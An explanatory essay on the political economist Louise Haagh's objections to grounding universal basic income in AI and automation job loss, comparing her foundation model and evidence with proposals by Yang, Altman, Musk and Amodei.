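# Louise Haagh's critique of automation and AI job loss as the rationale for basic income

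## Louise Haagh, basic income and the argument from job loss

A basic income, or universal basic income (UBI), is a regular cash payment to every individual, with no means test or behavioural conditions. People have defended it on many grounds, including personal freedom and the relief of poverty. In the past decade, the most publicised argument has been that machines and software will take over so much paid work that governments will have to get money to people some other way. Louise Haagh, a political economist at the University of York and a former chair of the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), supports a basic income but rejects that argument for it. She made most of her statements on automation between 2017 and the early 2020s. The argument has become more prominent since then because the heads of several leading AI companies now make versions of it.

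Haagh came to the subject through trade unions. She grew up in Denmark and spent several years of her youth in Latin America, according to the *Biography* page on her website. For her Oxford doctorate, she studied local unions in Chile and surveyed more than 400 of their leaders, according to the site's *Basic Income* page. Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship had deregulated the Chilean labour market and curbed the unions. Haagh concluded that the resulting insecurity was too entrenched for the democratic regime of 1990 to reverse. In liberal economic theory, workers were expected to move freely between jobs, but Chilean workers lacked the money and public services to do so safely.

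Haagh first heard of basic income in the summer of 2001 from Eduardo Suplicy, a senator of the Brazilian Workers' Party, who kept her at his home in São Paulo until nightfall to make sure she understood it. In *Louise Haagh (BIEN Co-Chair)*, a short memoir for the network's thirtieth anniversary, she writes that the idea appealed to her as a foundation for workers' rights and that she still largely sees it that way. She joined the politics department at York, also in 2001. The University of York's *Professor Louise Haagh* lists comparative research on labour markets and welfare in Chile, South Korea, Brazil, the Nordic countries and Britain. Denmark is especially important in that work because many Danes regard a basic income as a threat to the Nordic welfare state. In *The Developmental Social Contract and the Basic Income in Denmark* (2019), Haagh called that objection "not unreasonable"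 as a matter of public debate but too simple as an account of how Danish institutions work.

The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), founded in 1986, connects researchers and campaigners and is the main international body in the field. Haagh joined its executive committee in 2004, became co-chair in 2014 and served as its first sole chair from 2017 to 2020. She has also edited the journal *Basic Income Studies*, and in January 2017 she gave evidence on basic income to a House of Commons committee. Later that year she argued for basic income on the Robot Stage at a technology conference in Lisbon.

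Even so, Haagh hesitated when the publisher Polity asked her to write a book making the case for basic income. In *The Case for Universal Basic Income*, Haagh (2019) describes herself as "a skeptical supporter rather than an outright advocate". She agreed to write the book because she wanted to counter debates that present basic income as a response to crises, for instance "as compensation for automation".

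### What the payment is

The definition excludes one-off grants, because the payment is regular, and payments to a household head on everyone's behalf, because it goes to individuals. Haagh notes that people often compare a basic income with a public pension or a child allowance, which many countries already pay regardless of how recipients behave. Critics worry most about extending such payments to adults of working age and to people with property.

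A means test makes a payment depend on having little income or few savings, while conditionality makes it depend on behaviour, such as applying for a set number of jobs each week. Benefits often have both. In Britain, a government-backed review by the former minister Alan Milburn proposes a Youth Allowance whose recipients accept obligations. The review's proposed income floor would remain means-tested, though young people could do some part-time work before their payments began to shrink. Lee (2026), in *A Working State Needs a Basic Income*, objects that any such benefit still shrinks as a person's circumstances improve.

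In an example with invented figures, a woman without work receives a means-tested benefit of £800 a month. She takes a part-time job that pays £1,000 a month, and the benefit office withdraws 60 pence for every pound she earns. Her benefit falls by £600, to £200, so she now lives on £1,200 a month, £400 more than before she took the job.

If the £800 is instead a basic income, it does not change when she starts work, and she has £1,800 before tax. If the government funds the scheme by taxing all earnings at 30%, she pays £300 and ends up with £1,500, a gain of £700. The size of the gain depends on the tax rate. At 60% she would have £1,200, the same as under the means-tested benefit. The payment would still be more secure, because if her hours fell the next month, the £800 would arrive as before, without a new claim or an official reassessing her case.

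A negative income tax, the scheme that the economist Milton Friedman promoted, is similar. It pays people whose earnings fall below a threshold, and the payment shrinks as they earn more. With a guarantee of £800 and a reduction of 30 pence per pound earned, the same woman would receive £500 on top of her £1,000 wage. Her total would be £1,500, the same as under the basic income with a 30% tax. Unlike with a basic income, the state must know her earnings before it can pay her, and she would receive nothing once she earned about £2,670 a month. Friedman, whom Haagh quotes, wanted to assure a minimum to everyone in need "regardless of the reasons for their need".

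### The automation rationale

The argument that technology makes a basic income necessary (the automation rationale) is a chain of four claims. They are of different kinds, and a person can accept some and reject others.

The argument from job loss starts from a forecast that technology will remove many jobs and that new ones will not make up for them. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI is "a general labor substitute for humans" rather than a replacement for particular jobs (reported in Rogelberg, 2026, *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional*). If he is right, people who lose work to AI in one occupation cannot count on finding it in another. But in June 2026 David Sacks, until recently the White House's adviser on AI, said that Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had "begun to walk back their claims of massive job loss" (reported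 in Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). Sacks was arguing against public stakes in AI companies at the time, so he had a reason to play down the danger.

The next step in the argument is that wages will stop supporting many people. This too is a forecast, and it can come true without mass unemployment. In the essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) expects that people will find new jobs, as they have after earlier technological revolutions, but also that the price of many kinds of labour will fall "toward zero". On his account, people could have jobs and still earn little, so low unemployment figures alone would not refute him.

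The claim that no other support will suffice is partly a forecast and partly a judgement about what counts as enough. The economist Ioana Marinescu gave Rogelberg a practical reason for it. Unemployment insurance in the United States depends on a record of previous work, so it may fail the long-term unemployed and young people who have hardly worked. A government could instead close this gap by changing the insurance rules. Whether that would be enough depends on how many people lose work and for how long, which Marinescu calls uncertain.

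The last step is the conclusion that governments should pay everyone an income, which is a value judgement that does not follow from the forecasts alone. If software replaces call centre staff, that is a reason to help call centre staff. Justifying payments to surgeons and pensioners as well requires a further premise, such as that nobody can tell in advance who will lose out. Altman relies on a different one, that every citizen deserves a share in the new wealth.

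Some supporters prefer to base the last step of the argument on economics. The futurist Martin Ford, whose view Mureithi (2026) reports in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, argues that if jobs no longer give consumers purchasing power, something else must, or businesses will lack customers. That would justify distributing a great deal of money to many households, but it would not by itself show that the payments must be equal or unconditional, since people also spend means-tested benefits.

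### What the proposals contain

In a speech at Harvard in 2017, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said that society should explore ideas like a universal basic income so that everyone has "a cushion to try new ideas", as Rajan (2026) quotes him in *On UBI, UBW, and UEW*. He did not specify an amount or any benefit it would replace, and on funding he said only that people like himself should pay. He mentioned automation in the speech, but he presented the cushion as a way to let people start something new with less financial risk.

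Andrew Yang, an American entrepreneur who sought the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020, built his campaign on the automation rationale. He promised every adult citizen $1,000 a month, called the Freedom Dividend. A 10% value-added tax was meant to raise much of the money. People who already received certain benefits, such as food stamps, would have had to choose between those and the dividend. Someone receiving $700 a month in such benefits would have gained $300, while a well-paid engineer would have gained the full $1,000, before accounting for the new tax.

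Altman's 2021 essay contains the most detailed design. He proposed an American Equity Fund that would take 2.5% of the value of large companies each year, in shares, and 2.5% of the value of private land, in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive a yearly distribution of cash and shares. He valued US companies at $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion, and assumed that both would roughly double in ten years, to a total of $160 trillion. He subtracted 15% for the effect of the tax, leaving $136 trillion. A 2.5% levy on that would raise $3.4 trillion a year, or about $13,500 for each of 250 million adults. Altman did not propose abolishing any welfare programme, but he suggested that most other taxes might eventually be eliminated. He expected people to spend the money on services they chose in a competitive market, which would put pressure on government-funded ones.

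By 2026 he had moved further from income towards ownership. In May he told *The Atlantic* that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough, and he favoured giving citizens a share of AI computing capacity or a stake in a public wealth fund (Knight, 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). OpenAI had proposed such a fund that April in a policy paper that also called for stronger social safety nets (Fortune, 2026), so the fund would come on top of welfare. Accounts differ on how it would be financed. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, describes a 5% stake from each leading AI company, while the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1% to 5% for OpenAI's own contribution. Either way, a citizen's dividend would rise and fall with the companies' fortunes, which makes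 it a weaker guarantee than a fixed monthly sum.

Elon Musk makes the most generous promise with the fewest details. In April 2026 he wrote that a "universal high income", paid through federal cheques, was "the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI". Colliander (2026), in *Musks radikala AI-plan får stöd av kryptoförespråkare*, stresses that Musk means a high income, not a basic one. Musk has not said how much it would be, which tax would fund it, or what would become of existing benefits. He argues that AI and robots will raise output enough to prevent inflation, as Mullick (2026) reports in *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy*. At the White House on 29 September 2026 he again predicted a universal high income. When a reporter objected that people without jobs would miss out on better healthcare, he replied that "jobs have always changed",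 as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*.

In a 2026 essay that Knight quotes, Amodei wrote that if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour on a large scale, "a significant fraction of the labor force" will probably need long-term income support. He named a basic income, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains, as one way to provide it, but set no amount. Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*, reports that Amodei also wants tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and wage insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs.

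Jason Stockwood, Britain's investment minister, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the country would have to "soft-land those industries that go away" with "some sort of UBI" and lifelong learning. He had earlier suggested taxing technology companies to pay for it. Rogelberg took the January remarks to mean that the government was weighing the policy, but The Guardian's *Universal basic income could be used to soften hit from AI* reports that it is not official policy. The proposal specifies no amount, and a payment reserved for workers in declining industries would not be a basic income, because most people would never receive it. The "automation dividend" that Mureithi (2026) describes in *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation* would not be a basic income either, because it would use a tax on AI's productivity gains to fund an income floor only for displaced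 workers.

So people who give much the same reason have proposed quite different policies. Yang would have made some claimants give up their benefits in exchange, and Altman's first plan leaned towards having people buy services privately. OpenAI's paper, Amodei and Stockwood would all add to existing support. Amodei would start income support only after the job losses had happened, whereas Yang wanted to start paying at once.

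Yet the two designs could turn out the same. A parliament might vote to pay every adult £800 a month, for life and without conditions, with some members persuaded by forecasts about AI and others by Haagh's concern for workers' security. The woman with the part-time job would receive the same money whichever argument had persuaded more members. Does the reason for a basic income matter if the payment is the same?

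## Haagh's published argument against the automation rationale

Haagh thinks the reason given for basic income matters. Her clearest statement on automation came in early 2017, in a reply to Ruth Lister, a Labour peer and emeritus professor at Loughborough University. Lister had described her long hesitation over basic income in *Coming off the fence on UBI?*, a post for the campaign group Compass, whose management committee she chaired. Lister was coming round to the idea, though not because of automation. She warned that arguing from automation could lead people to debate whether the jobs would really disappear. She preferred to argue that the labour market already failed to give many workers adequate security.

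Haagh answered in *Basic Income's Radical Role* (2017), which Compass published before the website Social Europe carried it on 2 March. She agreed "that impending automation is not the fundamental basis for a basic income reform", but she also rejected Lister's preferred starting point, the growing insecurity of work, as the fundamental reason. For Haagh, the fault lies in the design of the welfare state, which gives people schooling and healthcare without judging their conduct but attaches conditions to the money they live on. That fault would remain even if every job were secure. Her use of "fundamental" still leaves room for automation as a further reason.

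Haagh raised five objections to the automation rationale in what she wrote and said between 2017 and 2021, though she never listed them in one place. They vary a good deal in strength. Some show only that the case for basic income can be made without appealing to automation, which is a weaker claim than that automation is a bad reason for it.

### Benefits that already fail people

When MPs questioned Haagh and six other witnesses in January 2017, she spent much of her time on the conditions attached to benefits. According to the Work and Pensions Committee's *Oral evidence* (2017), she said that British officials now checked on people in work as well as jobseekers. She read out the government's own guidance, under which a claimant with low earnings might have to work more hours, take on additional work or find a better-paid job. James Cartlidge, a Conservative MP, asked if that wasn't a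 good thing. Haagh replied that officials would have to scrutinise people every week that their hours or income changed, and that both the cost of this and the relationships it created were irrational.

She returned to the subject two months later in *Public purse*, an article for the journal of the Royal Society of Arts. The published title rejects basic income as a solution to unemployment, but the article is about conditions and motivation and never mentions automation. Haagh writes that, under the rules for people in work, an official may ask a woman to give up a job she enjoys because her pay falls short by an hour or two's wages. She argues that nobody can determine how far a person is responsible for her own unemployment, yet the state acts as if it could, while people who can live on an inheritance escape the checks. Her 2021 book chapter, *Welfare-as-Freedom, the Human Economy and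 Varieties of Capitalist State*, reports that at the height of these policies in the 2010s, a quarter of benefit claimants in both Britain and Denmark had their support reduced or curtailed at least once a year.

In a commentary for the think tank Friends of Europe, Haagh agreed with Heikki Hiilamo, a professor of social policy in Helsinki, that nobody needs to look to the future to find a case for basic income. In her 2019 book, she suggested that talk of artificial intelligence and "a workless society" might explain some of the scepticism about basic income.

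Declan Gaffney, a policy consultant who gave evidence beside Haagh, had a good answer. He told the Work and Pensions Committee that Britain had no sanctions regime as harsh as this until about 2012, and that a minister could relax it without an act of Parliament. So if the conditions are the problem, the government can change them. Haagh responded in her closing remarks that anyone who wants to ease the sanctions is really moving towards basic income. That was hasty, because Gaffney wanted milder sanctions but still reluctantly supported conditions. He believed that more people would drift out of the labour market without them. A better reply is that if one minister can soften the rules without Parliament, the next can harden them again. A government would find it harder to take away a payment that every voter receives, though it could still do so.

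### A passive argument

Some supporters of basic income say that employment has become so changeable that only a guaranteed income can protect people. Haagh observed in Social Europe that many trade unionists dislike this argument because it strikes "a passive note". Their dislike is understandable, since unions bargain over what jobs there will be and on what terms. If jobs are going to disappear whatever anyone does, a union has little left to discuss except the amount of the guaranteed income.

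Haagh would rather have governments decide what to do with the labour that technology frees, and she suggests care, health promotion and conservation. If software takes over the paperwork in an insurance office, some of the clerks could become care workers, but only if somebody pays for their training and the new jobs offer a decent wage. Haagh accepts that a basic income would do neither directly, but she expects it to help by changing the balance of power. She said yes when the Labour MP Karen Buck asked her whether employers would have to pay more for unpleasant work because people could refuse it.

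Peter Alcock, an emeritus professor of social policy, told the Work and Pensions Committee that jobs were not going to disappear, and that many of those remaining would be unattractive ones, such as caring, which a generous basic income would not give people an incentive to do. He and Haagh may both be right. Higher wages could fill these jobs, but public money pays for much of Britain's care, so taxpayers would have to fund a good part of those wages as well as the basic income.

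Another witness, Becca Kirkpatrick, chaired a branch of the public service union UNISON that already supported a basic income. Her members wanted it to meet people's present needs, ahead of any changes technology might bring, and she did not believe anyone would ever automate care. One branch cannot show what unions in general think, but its position fits Haagh's view that basic income appeals to unions more as a source of strength than as a consolation.

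The legal scholar Ava Liu, in *Beyond Redistribution*, takes the objection further than Haagh. Managers at companies such as Amazon choose which warehouse tasks to automate, and retailers chose self-checkout machines to shift work onto customers. Liu argues that if the state promises to support everyone who loses out, firms can automate more aggressively because somebody else will bear the cost. How far that is true depends on who funds the payment. A tax on the firms themselves, which Amodei has suggested, would make them bear part of the cost.

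A forecast of job loss also doesn't oblige anyone to be passive. Amodei forecasts job loss and also proposes incentives for employers to avoid layoffs. The complaint is fair against people who offer only cash, but they could answer it by offering more.

### Payment as compensation

The most distinctive part of Haagh's case is her contrast between compensatory welfare, which makes up for a loss, and constitutive welfare, which is a standing part of how society and the economy work. She compares secure subsistence with roads and the web. Schools, similarly, admit children without asking them to prove some misfortune. In a 2017 article for *Nature Human Behaviour*, which BIEN summarised for its members, Haagh rejected the idea of basic income as moral compensation for insecurity. She argued that this idea misses the main value of security, which is the control it gives people over their lives.

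She illustrates the difference with the International Monetary Fund, which argued cautiously for basic income in countries with weak public administration but against it in countries able to means-test. Haagh objects to the purpose this reasoning assumes, which is to compensate people for being poor. Given that purpose, the reasoning is hard to fault, because a government that can identify the poor has no need to pay everyone else. The same reasoning can be applied to the automation rationale, since officials who believe they can identify the people who have lost work to machines have a reason to pay only them.

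Suppose two neighbours each earn £2,000 a month and lose their jobs in the same week. One took calls for an insurer that has installed a chatbot, and the other fitted kitchens for a firm that has run out of orders. A scheme that pays £800 a month to people who lose work to automation would give the first neighbour £800 and the second nothing, though they lost the same wage. A basic income of £800 a month would go to both, and they would already have been receiving it while they worked.

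Even her claim is complicated, because the insurer may have planned the cuts before anyone mentioned a chatbot. His claim may be stronger than it looks, if his customers stopped ordering kitchens because they had lost their own jobs to AI. An official would have to investigate all this, and would often get it wrong. Haagh draws on the social theorist Richard Titmuss, who noticed that conservative critics of welfare regard spending without an identifiable cause as waste. Haagh replies that the search for causes is itself wasteful and requires coercion. She was writing about why people do or do not take particular jobs, but her point applies equally well to jobs lost to a chatbot.

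A small scheme of this kind already exists. *AI is speeding up the deadline for basic income* (2026), an opinion article on BIEN's website, describes an "AI Dividend" from two American nonprofits that would give $1,000 a month for a year to 25 to 50 workers who have lost pay, jobs or opportunities to AI. The initial funding of about $300,000 would pay for 25 of them. The article supports the impulse but not the design, because it is unclear how such a scheme would treat a graduate whom nobody hires or a freelancer whose rates collapse.

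The example of the two neighbours does not establish the case for basic income, because an ordinary unemployment benefit could also support both of them without anyone asking whether a chatbot had taken their jobs. The example counts only against compensation reserved for people who lose work to automation, which most of the technology leaders do not propose. Yang, Altman and Musk would pay the kitchen fitter too. Haagh's objection to their proposals has to be that the automation rationale affects the size and duration of a universal payment and the services that come with it.

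On the size of payments, Haagh writes that permanent security for everyone helps prevent income support from dwindling into handouts. Hiilamo's Friends of Europe article is blunter, warning that a payment designed merely to maintain consumption and prevent unrest would be "nothing more than a handout for the poor". Haagh wrote only the commentary below his article and did not repeat the phrase.

People who expect work to disappear often promise a larger basic income than Haagh does. Her 2021 chapter defines it as "a small regular income", to which people would add wages and other support, while Musk promises a high one. His promise follows from his forecast, because people without wages would need much more than a small payment. Such promises may not be affordable. Liu calls the result of Altman's plan, $13,500 a year after a decade, "fairly paltry", but the automation rationale itself doesn't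 require the payment to be small.

Haagh is more convincing on how long the payment should last. Compensation ends when the loss does. Once the call handler finds another job at £2,000 a month, she has no loss to compensate, but she still has an interest in secure subsistence. This is also why Haagh is unenthusiastic about one-off capital grants, which other reformers have proposed setting at £25,000 to £50,000. People who lose the money bear the risk alone, and it becomes easier to blame them and to justify means tests and sanctions. The same criticism would apply to a single distribution of shares in AI companies, but not to an annual dividend.

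There is a real danger to services, but automation is not its main source. At the 2017 hearing, the witness who wanted a basic income to replace most of the benefit system was Ben Southwood of the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, who argued that it would be simpler and improve incentives to work. Alcock recalled that the American writer Charles Murray would have withdrawn welfare services as well, arguing that people could buy their own. Neither argument relies on automation. The automation rationale is equally compatible with such cuts and with better services, but Haagh wants the argument for basic income to settle which should follow. She argues that anyone who commits to the payment should also commit to reforming the economy around it.

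### What happens when the crisis passes

Haagh dislikes crisis arguments for basic income, but she does not quite say that a case based on a crisis will fade when the crisis does. Gaffney gave MPs a history that suggests it will.

Gaffney first came across basic income in the 1970s and 1980s, when its supporters promoted it "in almost exactly the same terms". Factories were closing across the developed world, and many people believed that full employment had gone for good and that a basic income would allow some workers to leave the labour market or cut their hours. Employment largely recovered after the recessions of the 1980s and early 1990s, and interest in basic income waned. Gaffney, who opposed basic income, told this story to cast doubt on predictions about robots, but it is just as useful as a warning to people on Haagh's side.

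The pandemic is a more recent example of how governments behave in an emergency. In March 2020 Denmark lifted all behavioural conditions on benefit claimants. Britain introduced a scheme to support 80% of wages and raised its main means-tested benefit. Haagh notes that Britain in effect copied the more comprehensive Nordic system, but only temporarily. She did not want supporters of basic income to use the lockdowns as an argument against other ways of stabilising jobs and services.

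But crises sometimes leave permanent institutions behind, and the best example comes from Haagh's own work. In *Public purse* she credits the shared effort of the Second World War with weakening the distinction between the deserving and the undeserving poor. Unconditional education and healthcare followed in Europe and outlasted the war by decades. The 1980s are also little guide to what would happen if job losses turned out to be permanent. Gaffney himself said that nobody knew what would happen this time.

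### Who produces the wealth

Haagh's most philosophical objection is to an idea she traces to the British economist James Meade. In the 1960s Meade expected automation to change how societies should distribute income, because if machines do most of the producing, wages matter less and ownership of the machines matters more. On Haagh's reading, he dismissed progressive taxation, strong unions and minimum wages as out of date and kept only the universal allowance. She attributes to him the view that automation ends the social nature of production.

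She finds a related mistake in Philippe Van Parijs, the Belgian philosopher who helped found BIEN and wrote the best-known philosophical defence of basic income. He regards a good job as a scarce asset that gives its holder an advantage others would like to have, so he thinks it fair to tax that advantage and share the proceeds. Haagh objects that this treats the world as something people find and divide up. In her view, people create jobs through institutions and plans. The number of nurses in Britain depends on how many the government trains and how much it spends on hospitals. Talent is not fixed either, because people develop it at school and at work.

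If Haagh is right, a society that loses jobs to machines can decide what new work to organise as well as how to divide the proceeds, but people who receive only a dividend have no say in what new work is organised.

This is a good reply to anyone who regards the number of jobs as a fact of nature, but it is less effective against the forecast of job loss. Production can depend on the whole of society and still need few workers, as when an automated warehouse relies on public roads, courts and universities but employs almost nobody. The argument can even support a dividend. The 2026 article on BIEN's website argues that because AI was built on public research, power grids and a vast archive of human culture, the public should own part of the result. Haagh was also answering Meade and Van Parijs, not Amodei's later claim that AI can substitute for human labour in general. If Amodei is right,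 governments could still organise more care work, but they could not assume it would need people.

### Several reasons for one policy

Haagh's opponents have a strong practical reply: crisis arguments get attention, and a policy can have more than one justification. At the 2017 hearing, fear of automation helped give Haagh an audience, though her argument did not depend on it. Steve McCabe, the MP in the chair, opened the hearing by recalling a radio programme about robots and jobs, and suggested that this might make the subject more pressing. Buck said the current popularity of basic income rested largely on ideas about the changing world of work.

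The BIEN article develops the reply while conceding much of Haagh's argument. It accepts that the case for basic income never needed a prediction of mass unemployment and that earlier caution about automation was right. But it argues that AI adds an independent reason to act sooner, because AI may harm people in ways that existing benefits do not recognise. A designer might lose contracts without ever becoming unemployed, for example, and a universal payment would reach her before any official had identified the problem. BIEN notes that the opinions it publishes are not necessarily its own, so the article does not show that the network has changed its position since Haagh chaired it.

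Haagh can accept much of this. In her reply to Lister, she granted that basic income has "crisis-alleviating functions". She went further in a December 2017 interview with the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *No Evidence Universal Basic Income Will Make People Become 'Lazy'*, which she lists on her website. If large-scale job losses did occur, she said, a basic income would "certainly alleviate the effects" for individuals, in a way that states would find very hard to achieve otherwise. She added that people can exaggerate the impact of automation, because it depends so much on context. In the preface to her book, she hopes to show that people can support a basic income without fully agreeing on the reasons.

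Haagh resists arguments for basic income that rest on one cause and one remedy. In her book, she warns against presenting it as "a singular answer" to the insecurities of globalisation, a phrase Bill Jordan quotes in his review for the Citizen's Income Trust. People with different reasons can vote for the same payment, but they may disagree later.

Ten years after voting for £800 a month, parliament might return to the subject with unemployment low and a finance minister who wants to halve the payment. Members who voted for it because they expected machines to take most jobs would no longer have that reason to support it. Members who wanted people to be secure whatever happened to the labour market would still have reason to defend it, but there might be too few of them to prevent the cut. However, the payment might never have passed without the votes of those who expected mass job losses.

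## Haagh's alternative and the survey and cross-country evidence for it

Haagh wants governments to protect more than people's incomes. In what she calls the democratic humanist case, a basic income should give people lifelong security within a more democratic economy. Her 2019 book treats the equal payment as a means to that security rather than as a form of justice in itself. Left libertarians value basic income largely because it would let people choose how to live, including outside paid work. Haagh thinks people also need a settled occupation. In *Developmental Freedom and Social Order* (2007), she described people's "existential interest in work" as something welfare analysis had missed.

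Her 2021 chapter compares modern employees with feudal serfs, who owed labour to a lord but had a dwelling and land to live from. A well-paid employee today who falls ill can lose job and home. The comparison only works for security of home and livelihood, because serfs had little control over anything else.

### Four forms of control

In *Universal Welfare Design in a New Age*, Haagh divides security into four forms of control of time. A hospital nurse with a small son can illustrate them. She has dynamic control if her occupation is stable enough to plan around, so that she can begin a long midwifery course and expect a job at the end. Static control is having time to combine work, care and leisure, so that her shifts end before the nursery closes and she still gets a free evening. Cooperative control is equal standing with other people, so that she can question a consultant's decision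 without fearing for her job, and her husband gets up at night as often as she does. Constant control is underlying security that nobody can withdraw, such as an income and a home, which she would need most if she resigned.

A basic income directly supplies only part of constant control. It would give the nurse some money after she resigned, but it would not guarantee her flat or keep the nursery open later. Haagh expects the four forms to reinforce one another. For example, a nurse with money of her own can more easily refuse an extra night shift, and her refusal carries more weight if other hospitals are hiring. The 2021 chapter adds reproductive control to the list, which depends on arrangements such as parental leave.

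### The foundation model

Because a basic income does so little on its own, Haagh makes it the bottom layer of a larger system, with public services, social insurance and needs-based top-ups above it. She calls this the foundation model and explains it with a family trying to watch a football match over a fence. If they all stand on equal boxes, only the tall father can see. People concerned with health inequality want bigger boxes for shorter people, and distrust basic income because it gives everyone the same amount. Haagh would put an equal base under everyone and add boxes on top for those who need them.

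For example, a man who has had a stroke might receive a basic income of £800 a month, £500 from insurance linked to his old wage, and £300 towards the cost of care. Officials would still assess him for the £300 and might wrongly refuse it, but they could not take away the £800. The foundation model therefore keeps some of the tests Haagh criticises but limits the harm they can do. It also costs more than a basic income alone.

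Haagh rejects a negative income tax as the base because voters would see it as a payment for the poor. She adds that a country with enough formal employment to run one well would already have good insurance and services, and so would have no reason to adopt it. That doesn't quite follow, because a government with excellent services might still prefer a negative income tax, which can give a worker the same final income with less money passing through the treasury.

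She doesn't regard one-off capital grants as a substitute either, because they may not lead to anything stable in a person's life. Spent at £800 a month, a grant of £25,000 would last about two years and seven months, and one of £50,000 just over five years. After that, the recipient would be no better off than before the grant, unless they had bought something lasting.

Some people do buy something lasting, and Haagh describes an example in her 2019 article on Denmark. In 2016 and 2017, the Danish city of Aarhus gave 100 unemployed people unconditional development grants. Many of them needed a bicycle, a computer, a driving licence or dental treatment before they could carry out any plan. One man bought a van to start a business, but the law still restricted what claimants could own, so social workers had to consider having the city own the van or hiring it for him. Haagh uses the case to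 criticise rules that stop poor people from owning things. But it also shows what a lump sum can do that a small monthly payment can't, which fits her concession that capital grants could be part of a wider policy.

### The survey in São Paulo

Haagh's own evidence that income security and a settled occupation work best together comes from surveys of two urban constituencies in São Paulo, Brazil, reported in *Working Life, Well-Being and Welfare Reform* (*World Development*, 2011). She compared several sources of security and the kind of motivation that went with them, whereas most research on welfare and work tests whether a single benefit makes people less willing to take a job. She distinguished intrinsic motivation, an interest in the work itself, from instrumental motivation, in which work is a means to something else.

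Brazil was not paying a basic income, so Haagh used unemployment insurance and cash grants as stand-ins, because both provide money that does not come from a current job. Her statistical model included them along with other factors, such as employment stability.

She found that income security supported intrinsic motivation, and that the link was stronger among people who also had an occupational path, meaning work that they can progress in over the years. On her findings, a cash grant is more likely to go with an interest in the work itself for a woman training as a dental assistant than for one who cleans a different office every week. Stable employment in particular strengthened the link, especially among women. More schooling also strengthened it, but the link was present among people with little schooling too. On her website, Haagh calls the effect "much stronger" for people with an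 occupational path but gives no figure.

The survey cannot show that the security caused the motivation. Unemployment insurance in Brazil generally comes with formal employment, so the people who had it probably differed from those who did not in the kind of work they did and in their employers. Motivation could also lead to security, if people who enjoy their work stay in it longer and so build up both a career and a right to insurance. A statistical model can adjust for differences the survey recorded, such as schooling, but not for those it missed, such as temperament or a supportive family.

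Unemployment insurance and cash grants in Brazil are also imperfect stand-ins for a basic income. The insurance runs out, and the grants went mainly to poor households, often with conditions. Neither provides the permanent, unconditional security that Haagh considers the whole point of a basic income. The survey is better evidence for her view that one source of security is not enough. An opponent of basic income could use it to argue for spending the money on training and stable jobs instead.

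### Denmark and the country indices

Haagh's larger comparison covers about two dozen members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, around 2000 and again in the mid-2010s. She scores each country separately on its tax structure and on what she calls human development spending. She finds that countries with broad, high taxes tend to spend more on human development, and that the Nordic countries, especially Denmark and Sweden, stand out.

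The tax score starts with total tax as a percentage of GDP, multiplied by four. Haagh adds twice the top rate of income tax and subtracts ten points for each multiple of the average wage at which that rate begins. In Denmark the top rate began at 1.2 times the average wage in 2016, a deduction of 12 points. In the United States it began at 9.6 times in 2009, which would mean a deduction of 96. The rest of the score comes from taxes on profits and dividends and from recent trends. Haagh marks down a tax that falls only on the rich, which many people would call progressive, because it often means that everyone else earns or contributes too little to sustain good services.

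In the spending score, each percentage point of GDP in government spending adds four points. A percentage point spent on public education adds another 20, one spent on training and job creation adds 200, and one spent on childcare adds 300. Haagh's reason for these weights is that small budget items can make a large difference to people's lives. She acknowledges that there is no "right" way to choose them.

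These weights have a large effect on the results. By her formula, Denmark's spending score rises from 1,043 to about 1,537, and childcare accounts for roughly 400 of the 494 extra points. Britain's score rises from 539 to 790 because its childcare figure went up, even though its spending on training and job creation fell from 0.26% of GDP to 0.06%. Between 2005 and 2011, recorded childcare spending as a share of GDP grew to between 2.5 and 3 times its earlier level in Denmark, Sweden, France and Britain. Those years included a financial crisis, so part of the increase may reflect a change in what statisticians counted as childcare.

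Even without childcare, Denmark would still have the highest spending score in the mid-2010s, at about 911, with Sweden second at 741. Denmark spent 1.82% of GDP on training and job creation, about thirty times the British share.

The link between the two scores is less informative than it looks, partly because total tax is a large part of one, total public spending is part of the other, and governments that collect more can spend more. The sample is also small, and the Nordic countries share so much history that they are hardly independent cases. Their wealth, small populations or high levels of trust might explain both the taxes and the services. Haagh says that her graphs do not show direct causes.

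According to Haagh, Denmark has supported the unemployed since 1907 through state-subsidised voluntary insurance, with basic assistance beneath it. To turn this into the foundation model, the government would mainly have to remove the means tests and behavioural conditions from the basic assistance. In 2010, Britain spent a sixth as large a share of GDP as Denmark on income support for the unemployed, but five times as large a share on administering benefits and checking claimants' behaviour.

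Denmark has moved away from Haagh's ideal in some respects. From the 1990s it adopted "flexicurity", which combines easy hiring and firing with benefits and training. In 2010 the government halved the maximum period of unemployment insurance to two years, and by one estimate 80,000 people lost their cover over the next few years. But Danish authorities also investigated the harm that benefit sanctions did. Haagh reports that sanctions became less frequent after 2011, and that the number of people living without work, benefits or other income of their own fell from about 20,000 in 2010 to 11,000 in 2015.

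Haagh credits a Danish tradition of rights and public scrutiny with limiting the damage. Falling unemployment also helped. Relative to the number of unemployed people, the group without any income shrank from 12.3% to 9%, a fall of about a quarter rather than almost a half. Denmark's experience supports her claim that strong institutions soften harsh policies, but Denmark has never had a basic income, so its experience cannot show what one would add.

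### The equality paradox

Haagh uses these comparisons to explain what she calls the equality paradox, in which inequality makes a basic income look most urgent where it is hardest to sustain. She adapts the idea from the sociologists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme, who argued in 1998 that pension systems that included the better-off reduced inequality more than systems aimed at the poor. Well-paid people who expect a good pension have a reason to support the taxes that fund it. Haagh applies this to the whole welfare state. She warns that in a very unequal country, a basic income may go to everyone but make a real difference only to the poor, and it would then be as vulnerable as any other benefit for the poor.

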